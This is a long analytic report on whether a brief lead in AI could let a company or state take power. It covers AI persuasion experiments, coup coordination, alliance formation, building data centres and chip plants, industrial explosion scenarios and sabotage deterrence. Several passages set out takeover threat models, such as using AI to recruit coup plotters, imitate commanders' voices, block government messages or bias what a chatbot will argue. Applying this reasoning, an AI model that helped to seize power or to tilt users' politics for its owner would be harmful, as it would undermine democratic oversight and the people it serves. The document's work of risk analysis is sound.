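In September, open-weight models accounted for most of the usage on Vercel's service, yet customers spent 77% of their money on closed ones. Many buyers evidently thought the closed models were enough better to be worth about eight times the price for some tasks. Vercel handles only part of the market, and its customers are mostly software developers, who can switch easily. Still, closed models' share of spending fell quickly, from more than 96% to 77% in three months.

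Lisk (2026), a research paper from New York University's business school, studied how OpenRouter's users respond to prices. If an open-weight model became 10% cheaper, its average open-weight competitor would lose about 1.3% of its use, while the average closed model would lose less than 0.1%. On these figures, open-weight and closed models hardly compete with each other on price. Most of the rise in Vercel's figures came later, so customers may since have become more willing to switch.

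Developers can still charge more for a model that nobody else can match. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Days later, OpenAI cut the price of a smaller model by 80%. Fortune (2026) reported in June that overall token prices had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, yet spending on AI models had doubled since late 2025. The market data firm YipitData found that average prices fell by 39% in the second half of 2025 but only about 6% in the part of 2026 it covers. It thinks prices steadied partly because large companies were willing to pay for the best models.

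A company can therefore charge a high price while it leads, but competition pushes the price down once rivals can do the same work. The returns on McLean and Pontiff's signals fell in a similar way, but an AI company can move its customers to a new model. Even a lead of a few weeks can be worth a lot of money if the company keeps regaining it.

### Money from investors

Investors provide money much faster than customers do. In 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion in a round that valued it at $300 billion, and Anthropic raised $13 billion at $183 billion. The amounts were much larger in 2026:

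- OpenAI raised $122 billion early in the year.
- Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026).
- In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported.

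Anthropic raised $146 billion from two share sales within six months, more than 40 times its free cash flow in the first half of the year. Plenty of investors bought shares despite getting very little control. In November, Anthropic sold only about 5% of the company, and its seven co-founders kept 50.1% of the vote on most matters through a single share.

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public took months and required it to disclose its finances, its largest contracts and its main risks. It published its prospectus on 26 October and its shares began trading on 19 November, but it had filed a confidential draft almost six months earlier. A company that wanted to hide its plans would probably prefer to raise money privately.

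Investors will provide only so much money, even to the leaders. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would have to sell two thirds of itself to raise $1 trillion, and an offer that large would push the price down. Valuations also change quickly. Before the IPO, some investors cut their valuations of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its figures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

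Investors fund AI companies even when rivals have similar AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each raised more than $120 billion in 2026, although the lead between American laboratories usually lasts only weeks. Investors may be betting that the whole market will grow, in which case they don't need to know who will be ahead next year. But funding both companies also gives the runner-up the money to compete. If a company and its nearest rival each raise $100 billion, neither gains an advantage over the other, even if both are now much richer than everyone else.

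Investors eventually compare OpenAI with Anthropic. In September OpenAI hoped to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and is struggling to raise even that much, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026). Some investors think Anthropic's stock market debut hurt OpenAI more than it hurt any other company.

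### After the lead has gone

An AI company that loses its lead keeps its cash. Investors who buy new shares can sell them to someone else but can't ask the company for a refund, so OpenAI still has its $130 billion even though its sales have stalled. A former leader would also keep any trading profits unless a court froze them. But future sales and the share price depend on what customers and investors expect, so a leader that wants to buy other companies with its shares has to do it while those expectations are high.

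OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. At that rate, $130 billion in cash would last a little under three years. That is much longer than any AI lead measured so far, though the money would run out sooner if the company also spent it on bootstrapping.

Much of the money is also already committed. Anthropic has signed compute contracts worth $630 billion, and about 70% of that, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, by Tully's count. The non-cancellable part is more than twice the roughly $200 billion Anthropic would have had after its stock market debut. If Anthropic lost its lead and its customers, it would still owe its suppliers, but it would also have the right to use a lot of compute, which it could use itself or perhaps rent out.

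Some of those suppliers are also investors and rivals. Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed about $114.5 billion to Google. Daily Sabah describes this kind of arrangement as circular financing. Google also sells the models that are now taking Anthropic's customers on OpenRouter. A company trying to bootstrap would therefore have a competitor that provides part of its money, runs many of its computers, and has the motive and the means to object.

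## Allies: experiments on persuasion and the record of coalition-building

A company can pay lobbyists and supporters, but people who help only for pay may back out when helping becomes dangerous. A company trying to take over a government needs a few people to take serious risks, such as a general who ignores an order. It also needs many more to vote in its favor, or at least not to resist. Experiments on AI persuasion deal almost entirely with this larger group. Researchers can measure how far a chatbot moves opinions or whether it gets people to sign a petition, but they can't test whether it could persuade a general to mutiny.

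### How far a chatbot moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again. Those who talked to the most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved 11.8 points further than a control group. A month after talking to an older version, people still showed 36 to 42% of the original effect.

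In a Nature paper the same year, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of that gain remained a month later. They put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

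Accounts of the American results differ on who moved most. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports a shift of 3.9 points for likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris AI. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports 2.3 points for that group and nearly four for Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump AI. Shifts were larger in Canada and Poland, at about 10 points, in samples that Scientific American puts at about 1,500 and 2,100 people. But a Trump voter who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 on Harris is still a Trump voter, and Science News notes that the chatbots seldom changed how anyone planned to vote.

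In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with expert persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Of the people who had opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

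Some earlier work found no such advantage. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* (2025) compared a chatbot with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds and found no evidence that the chatbot did better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between AI and humans. The 2026 experiments deserve more weight because they used newer models and much stronger human opponents.

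The effects fade, however. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A leader therefore has to turn changed opinions into something durable before they revert. Winning an election does this, but if a country votes every two years, a six-month lead that begins at a random time has only a one-in-four chance of including an election.

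### From opinions to actions

Getting people to act seems to be different from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. To sign, they had to enter a name and an email address on a separate website. People who had talked to the AI about the petition were more likely to sign than people who had talked to an AI about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

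The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, or practically zero. Packing the conversation with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for winning signatures, though it still increased them. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, and won signatures mostly among people who already supported it.

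For a company seeking allies, this suggests that AI is better at mobilising sympathisers than at turning opponents into activists, so the company would need to have sympathisers already. Signing a petition also takes only a minute and carries almost no risk, so even a 20-point increase is weak evidence of how many people would break the law for the company. The larger gifts a fundraising AI obtained are only slightly better evidence. In the June 2026 experiments, people persuaded by AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, and those persuaded by canvassers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither effect was detectable.

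### Better models or better training

The 2025 experiments in Science by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that having the best general model matters less for persuasion than other factors, so an AI leader may not have a large advantage over its rivals. The table shows how many extra points of opinion change each improvement produced.

| Improvement | Extra points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
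| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size | 3.5 |
| Persuasion training, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, leading closed models | 0.6 |
| A prompt telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

The persuasion training in the table used 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A follower could therefore use a model that runs on a laptop to match the persuasiveness of a much larger one, if the follower had the conversations to train on.

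Compute gives a smaller advantage. If American laboratories trained their models on 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, in line with the Institute for Progress's estimate of the overall gap, the trend in the table would make those models about 1.9 points more persuasive. With only twice as much compute, the advantage would be half a point. These figures may be too high, because the trend comes mostly from models that the researchers had trained identically. Among models that developers had trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference.

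Some of the benefit does go to whoever has the best model, since OpenAI's ordinary improvements to GPT-4o raised its persuasiveness by 3.5 points between versions. But GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably larger, were less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o, so persuasiveness evidently doesn't rise consistently with general ability.

AI's advantage over humans in persuasion comes largely from how fast it writes. In the June 2026 experiments, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A model six months behind the leader also writes much faster than any debater, so it should have most of this advantage.

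These experiments don't show how persuasive a model far more capable than today's could be. A superhuman persuader might find methods that no current model uses, and the trend in the table would then be a poor guide.

### When people hear from two AIs

In nearly all of these experiments, only one side has an AI, but in an election every side can buy access to good models. Few researchers have tested what happens when people hear from opposing AIs, and most of those who did gave both sides the same model.

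The clearest test of whether one AI can undo another's persuasion is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told those participants that the AI had misled them, and a second copy of the model corrected the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below where it had started. A repeat with the standard GPT-4o gave similar results.

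So the second AI more than cancelled the first one's effect, but it had the advantages of speaking last, being able to target the exact false claims, and usually defending the truth. The participants also knew by then that someone had deceived them, which people in a real campaign might never find out. In the June 2026 experiments, people were barely more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

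Two other groups had AIs debate in front of the same person. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people made 507 judgments on obscure scientific topics. Both studies compared a debate with a single AI that argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time. The table shows how often people were right before and after.

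| Experiment | One AI | Two opposing AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, about half of the participants who had started out right switched to the wrong answer after hearing a single AI argue for it. When AIs argued opposing sides, people tended to move toward the better-supported answer. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the people who heard a debate also began with more wrong answers to correct, which may account for part of their larger gain.

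A leader with false claims to spread would therefore do worse against an opponent with equal AI. But many political choices have no correct answer, and one side may be easier to argue persuasively. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment in which voice AIs argued either that something had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough. Arguing "not far enough" moved opinions about two and a half times as much as arguing "too far". Each participant heard only one side, but the result suggests that the effects of two equally good AIs on opposite sides wouldn't always cancel out.

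None of these experiments tested a leading model against one six months older. Suppose the leader's AI moves people 13 points, the follower's moves them 11 points the other way, and the effects simply add. A voter who talks to both then moves 2 points toward the leader. If 5% of voters talk to both, average opinion moves 0.1 points, compared with 0.65 points if they talk only to the leader's AI. The leader would therefore gain more from keeping its rival away from voters than from having a slightly better model.

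An AI company may already have the access it needs, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In one of Costello and colleagues' experiments, for example, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. A company could similarly make its models refuse to argue for a political opponent's positions. Customers who noticed could move to another chatbot, and Vercel's figures show that some customers switch quickly.

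Rivals can also weaken a persuasive AI without having one of their own. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Some first saw a short message warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest version of the warning cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, and the share of people who reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. Knowing that an AI is meant to persuade them doesn't seem to protect people. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that argued against conspiracy theories was about as persuasive when participants knew its purpose. An AI that campaigns for its owner would give opponents an obvious reason to call it biased.

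Rivals could also reply quickly. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments run in the days after the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. In both, talking to an AI reduced belief in new conspiracy theories about the event. A campaign that depends on voters hearing only one version of a story may have just a few days before they hear another, if the rival can reach them.

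### Why officers join a coup

A coup needs far fewer people than an election, but they have to take far greater risks. Singh's *Seizing Power* examines 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of coups fail. Singh treats them as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else will do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers find it hard to tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Officers therefore try to join whichever side they expect the others to join.

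A simple version of the game shows why their opinions may matter less than their expectations. Say that an officer gains W by being on the winning side and loses L by being on the losing side. The officer also prefers the government by an amount v, and thinks the coup will succeed with probability p. Joining the coup is the better choice if

p > 1/2 + v/(2(W + L))

If W + L is 100 and v is 10, the officer joins when the coup seems more than 55% likely to succeed. An AI that talked the officer out of any preference for the government would lower this threshold to 50%. But if the plotters seize the television station and a few generals endorse them, the officer's estimate might jump from 30% to 60% within an hour. If other officers reason the same way, they all join, which makes the coup succeed.

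Singh found that coups tended to succeed when the plotters could project control and make victory look inevitable. Plotters can hold high office and still fail to do this. The leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but the coup collapsed in three days.

A brief AI lead could therefore be enough for a coup. AI might help plotters predict which units would waver, imitate commanders' voices, or block the government's messages, and it would need to work for only a few hours. If the coup succeeds, the new rulers could stay in power even after losing the AI lead, because nobody wants to be the first to rebel. But expectations can turn against the plotters just as quickly. A president who appears live on a channel the plotters don't control may do more to stop them than a better AI model would.

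The plotters also need time to recruit a core group before they act, and anyone they approach may report them. If they approach 20 officers and each has a 5% chance of reporting them, the chance that nobody does is 36%. If better AI helped them choose people with only a 2.5% chance, it would be 60%. These percentages are invented, but they show how a modest improvement in judging people could matter a great deal. A rival with equally good AI could block this only if it found out about the plot or if the government used similar AI to watch its own officers.

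### States that unite against a threat

Governments usually have longer to decide than officers do, and more reason to resist the leader. The political scientist Stephen Walt contrasts balancing, in which states ally against a threat, with bandwagoning, in which they join it. In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), he argues that balancing is usually safer, because joining the dominant power means "placing one’s trust in its continued benevolence". In *The Origins of Alliances*, which draws on Middle Eastern alliances from 1955 to 1979, he adds that states respond to threats and not just to power. A country that gains much better AI without seeming hostile may therefore provoke less resistance.

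Bandwagoning does happen. Very weak states are more likely to do it, according to Wikipedia's *Balance of threat*, and so are states that have no other allies available or face a war already in progress, according to Wikisum's *Walt*. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller (1994) argues that states often join a rising power for what they can gain, even when nothing threatens them. An AI leader could offer them cheap medicine, better weapons or a share of its growth.

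A short lead weakens such an offer. If a government expects another country to have similar AI in six months, it can wait and see who offers more, much as ASML could wait for the second-placed company. The second-placed country can also warn everyone what the leader intends. Cortés faced no such rival, or at least not for long, when he recruited Tlaxcala.

The leader would also have to convince its new allies that it won't turn on them once it no longer needs them. According to Wikisum's summary, Walt argues that members of a balancing alliance can trust each other because each is defending itself, whereas a dominant power has to give something up to be believed. An AI leader could, for example, let allies run its best model on chips in their own territory, which would make its promise more credible but give away part of its lead.

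Governments also need time to form a coalition against a leader. Formal talks on the treaty that created NATO began in July 1948, and the members signed it in April 1949. Nine months is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China in AI. Governments that are already allied could act sooner, by blocking exports or sharing intelligence without a new treaty. But a leader that hid its progress for several months might face no organised opposition until late in its effort. Secrecy would also make it harder to attract allies, since few governments would join a leader whose strength they couldn't see.

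### What the Pentagon bought

AI companies have taken longer to reach agreements with governments than one American laboratory's lead over another usually lasts. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million 17 months later, in June 2025. About a month after that, in July, the Pentagon announced contracts with the same maximum value for Anthropic, Google and xAI.

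Under these contracts, the Pentagon bought AI services but didn't commit to backing any company's political aims. Such a commitment would presumably take much longer to arrange, if it were possible at all. A supplier might still gain influence as the armed forces came to depend on its model, but the Pentagon also had three competitors under contract and could switch to one of them.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to put its own models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Replacing Anthropic's models was slower, and the order gave the Pentagon six months to do it. A company that loses the government's favour may therefore stay inside its systems for months,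 which is longer than its technical lead over other American laboratories would usually last, but the government would be watching it closely and would already have decided to remove it.

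## Hardware: how long data centres, chip plants and robots take to build

Machines could do the work of some of the soldiers, officials and engineers a leader fails to recruit, but building them takes time. Sytsma estimates that a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years to build and a chip plant 2.5 to 6.5 years. The fastest data centres now start running, at least partly, in less than 1.25 years, but chip plants still take years.

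### Data centres: chips first, permits later

Elon Musk's AI company xAI is one of the quickest builders of data centres. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* tracks xAI's first large site, in Memphis, Tennessee, mainly through satellite images and company statements. Work on the site, a former Electrolux building, began on 24 April 2024. By 2 September, 131 days later, it had computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

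The second site, Colossus 2, is several times larger. Its construction dates and computing power, in megawatts (MW), come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

| Months after land clearing | Progress at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 (February 2025) | Clearing begins beside an existing building |
| 6 | Batteries and 121 chillers are in place, but the gas turbines aren't fully connected |
| 8 | The first cluster of chips runs, with 239 MW |
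| 13 | Mississippi permits a permanent gas plant, and computing power reaches 490 MW |
| 16 | Computing power reaches 946 MW |
| 21 | The site joins the public electricity grid |
| 29 | The temporary turbines are due to be gone |

The grid connection came only around the start of December 2026, according to Skidmore's *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (2026). Skidmore also dates the site's opening to January 2026 rather than October 2025, which would make the wait for the first cluster about eleven months instead of eight. Announcements are a poor guide here, since Musk spoke of a gigawatt when the site had cooling for only about 350 MW, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026).

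Colossus 2 grew so quickly partly because xAI didn't wait for the grid or for federal permits. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* found that the company had installed 59 gas turbines without federal clean-air permits, which could have taken years to get. The company and Mississippi's regulators argued that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile and temporary. SpaceX has since agreed to remove them by July 2027, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year* (2026).

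The penalties for rushing have been small so far. Regulators sought about $6.1 million over earthworks that started too early at three sites, less than 0.02% of the $35.8 billion that Colossus 2 had cost by June. Penalties of that size would hardly deter a company planning to seize power. But civil rights groups are suing over the turbines, and before December a court order to shut them off could have stopped most of the computing on the site.

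Other developers are slower. GlobeSt (2026) reported that the gigawatt-scale sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Once a building has its roof, Epoch AI allows another 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks of chips and connect the network, and longer if power or cooling is late. In its *Changelog*, Epoch AI moved the expected opening of two buildings at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, from July to November 2026, a delay equal to most of a six-month lead.

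### Chip plants: the empty building waits

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026). The City of Phoenix dates volume production to late 2024, three to four years later. TechPowerUp says the plant took nearly five years, compared with about two for a typical plant in Taiwan. The longer figure fits better if the count starts in 2020, when TSMC announced the project.

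The second plant has taken longer. In December 2022, EP&T Magazine's *TSMC chip fab underway in Arizona* (2022) reported that construction had begun and that production would start in 2026. The date later slipped to 2028. In January 2026, TSMC brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). The new date is still about a year later than TSMC first promised. TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona plant on 4 December 2026, but GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) found no public production date for it.

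TSMC finished its second Arizona building in 2025, but Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, expected the chipmaking machines to arrive in the last quarter of 2026. Before they arrive, the builders have to show that the temperature, pressure and humidity inside stay steady. Tom's Hardware reports that a machine may then take only hours or days to install and tune. Getting the whole production line to work can take up to a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025).

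### One schedule, with and without better AI

AI could help most with planning and paperwork. It can draw up plans, check them for clashes, write permit applications overnight and reorder the work when a delivery is late. It could also watch a building site through cameras and tell inexperienced workers what to do next. But it can't make concrete set much faster, and it can't do physical work until it has robots.

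The table applies this to a chip plant. The 15 months for the building comes from Hartware, which reports that TSMC has cut that phase overseas from about six quarters to four or five. The 12 months for the last step is TrendForce's upper figure. The other starting times are guesses, and all the savings are assumptions.

| Step | Months now | Months with much better AI (assumed) | What still takes time |
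|---|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | 9 | 3 | Hearings and notice periods |
| Building, power and clean rooms | 15 | 11 | Concrete, steel and the number of crews that fit on the site |
| Delivery and installation of machines | 6 | 5 | Suppliers' own output |
| Making the production line work | 12 | 8 | Each test wafer spends months in the plant |
| Total | 42 | 27 | |

A leader that started building a chip plant this month would finish in March 2029, more than a year after TSMC's second Arizona plant is due. Even if AI eliminated the time needed for design and permits and doubled the months saved at every other step, the plant would still take 15 months. Anyone with a six-month lead therefore has to use chips from plants that others already own.

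It is less clear whether a leader could build a data centre in time. If better AI halved the eight months that Colossus 2 needed for its first cluster, a leader could have new chips running after four months, with two months of its six-month lead left. To do this, it would need a site, a source of power and a supplier willing to deliver the chips immediately.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought describes a more ambitious scenario, an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories make more robots and factories, and each round adds to the workforce for the next. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without people, and finally manufacturers learn to place individual atoms. Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week.

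The first doubling would be much slower, taking about a year by Forethought's estimate. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure. It calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If growth depended only on robots, their number could double in a couple of months. But robots also need steel, motors, chips, electricity and a place to work, so the industries that supply these, and the machines those industries use, have to grow alongside them.

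Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated the fastest rate at which an economy like America's could grow if machines did all the work. He used US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He estimated that output could double about once a year, or in "well under two years" with construction delays included.

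That is far faster than any economy grows now, mainly because people consume about four fifths of what they produce. Building more factories makes little sense without enough workers to staff them. If machines can do the work instead, nearly all output can go into expansion.

Reinvestment alone wouldn't double the world's capital in a year, though. Forethought puts that capital at about $400 trillion, and the world produces about $100 trillion a year. If the world invested all of its output, capital would grow by 25% in the first year, before wear and tear, and would take about three years to double. To double in one year, an economy would have to run on capital worth only about a year of its output. This is possible because much of the $400 trillion is houses, shops and offices, which robots don't need.

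The economy could double in less than the estimated year, because Binder assumes the production methods of 2017, which engineers designed around human hands and wages, and ignores savings from larger volumes. Better AI would also improve the robots and the factory layouts. But doubling would take 20 months if the economy reinvested only half its output, and closer to two years, at today's costs, if it gave up fossil fuels.

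The larger problem for a leader is that this machine economy doesn't exist yet, so it would spend its six-month lead bidding for machine tools. Binder thinks total production would take several years to double at first, because robots and the machine tools for making them are both scarce. Electricity output would take about four years to double, then two more to double again.

Once the explosion is under way, the value of a head start depends on the doubling time:

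leader's output ÷ follower's output = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

This assumes the leader and the follower start with equally large industries and follow the same path. In Binder's example, a two-year lead with a one-year doubling time gives the leader four times the follower's output. At the same doubling time, a six-month lead gives it only 1.4 times. If the doubling time fell to a month, about the starting rate in Davidson's most favourable case for a single company, a six-month lead would give it 64 times the output. The case for a decisive industrial lead therefore depends on the later, faster doublings, and a follower has years to catch up in AI before they begin.

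### What robot makers and wartime factories have managed

Several industries have grown very quickly, though no country has gone through an industrial explosion. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates current robot production.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
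| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid robots double fastest, but from a tiny base. Buyers mostly want them for research and marketing because they can't yet do much useful work. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners.

Wars show what happens when demand jumps and money stops mattering. The last column below follows from Denain and Rivière's growth rates.

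| Product | Yearly growth in output before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | ×1.25 | ×2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | ×2.57 | ×4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | ×1.32 | ×1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about ×1 | ×4.65 | 5 months |
| Small camera-guided drones, worldwide, Ukraine war | ×1.11 | ×1.32 | 30 months |
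| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about ×1 | ×1.7 | 16 months |

Some of these beat Forethought's year, with human workers and 1940s technology. But they measure the output of one product, not the whole industrial base. American car factories switched to military vehicles, and tank output could grow quickly because the rest of the economy supplied the steel, workers and buildings. AI data centres are now growing in the same way. The record for computing power at a single site doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Spending on AI data centres, computing hardware and networks has risen from 0.7% to 1.4% of American GDP. A sector can keep growing like this while it is small, but an industrial explosion would have to continue after the rest of the economy had been converted.

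A leader with only months may benefit more from converting existing factories than from an industrial explosion. Building a new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, and Denain and Rivière think a full conversion in the United States could take as little as six months.

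A shortage of parts then limits production. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gearboxes between its motors and joints, and the world's entire supply of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think builders would spend much of 2028 preparing factories, and the world could be making humanoids at a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, perhaps 5 to 10 million. They assume ordinary human managers throughout, so a leader with much better AI might be faster, but it would have to be far faster than their schedule to have many humanoids within six months.

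Drones are easier to build than the other hardware in this section, and the most likely to reach useful numbers before a short lead ends. Wartime production of small camera-guided drones began in workshops, without purpose-built factories, and passed two million a year. A large supply of drones would matter more for a coup than for outgrowing the world economy.

### Rivals with bigger factories

A follower that catches up in AI can use it in its own factories, which may be larger than the leader's. If the follower's industry is twice the size of the leader's and both double every year, a leader with a six-month start produces 71% as much as the follower. The leader would need a year's start to match the follower's output.

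Construction speed also matters. An American leader that starts building a robot factory today would open it in month 24 or later. A Chinese follower that gets equally good AI in month 6 and starts building then could open its factory between months 12 and 15. If the American leader converted a car plant instead, it would finish between months 6 and 10, two to nine months ahead of the follower.

China also has the robot suppliers. Its manufacturers sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American firm Boston Dynamics, and the suppliers, assemblers and customers are close together, so they can improve designs quickly. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race. However, the United States is far ahead in computing hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia has about 7%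 of the capacity of Colossus 2. A Chinese follower might therefore have the factories but too few chips to run them all.

### Refusing to supply

Rivals can also withhold what the leader needs. Advanced chips are made in steps spread across the world, and Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would need about 19 months to recover. If output doubled every week, as Forethought thinks might eventually happen, it would need less than two weeks. Cutting off trade would therefore hurt the leader most at the beginning, while growth is still slow, which is also when a short lead matters.

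Even a friendly supplier may withhold its best technology. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* reported that Taiwan's parliament passed a law that bars TSMC from exporting its most advanced process and requires government approval for its foreign investments. A country that depends on TSMC's American plants will therefore stay somewhat behind Taiwan in chips, however good its AI is.

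A refusal to sell to the leader is hard to sustain, because suppliers lose sales and any supplier that sells anyway can charge very high prices. It also doesn't affect the chips, robots and drones the leader already has. A leader that expects an embargo will stockpile first, so rivals have to act before they are sure what the leader intends.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, uses satellite photographs, permits and company statements to track 86 data centres that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Its estimates of cooling capacity from the photographs were almost exactly right at the two sites where it knew the true figure. A government with its own satellites and spies can presumably see more, and it can also attack the sites it finds.

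Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence rather than risk domination. Knowing this, each state should hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

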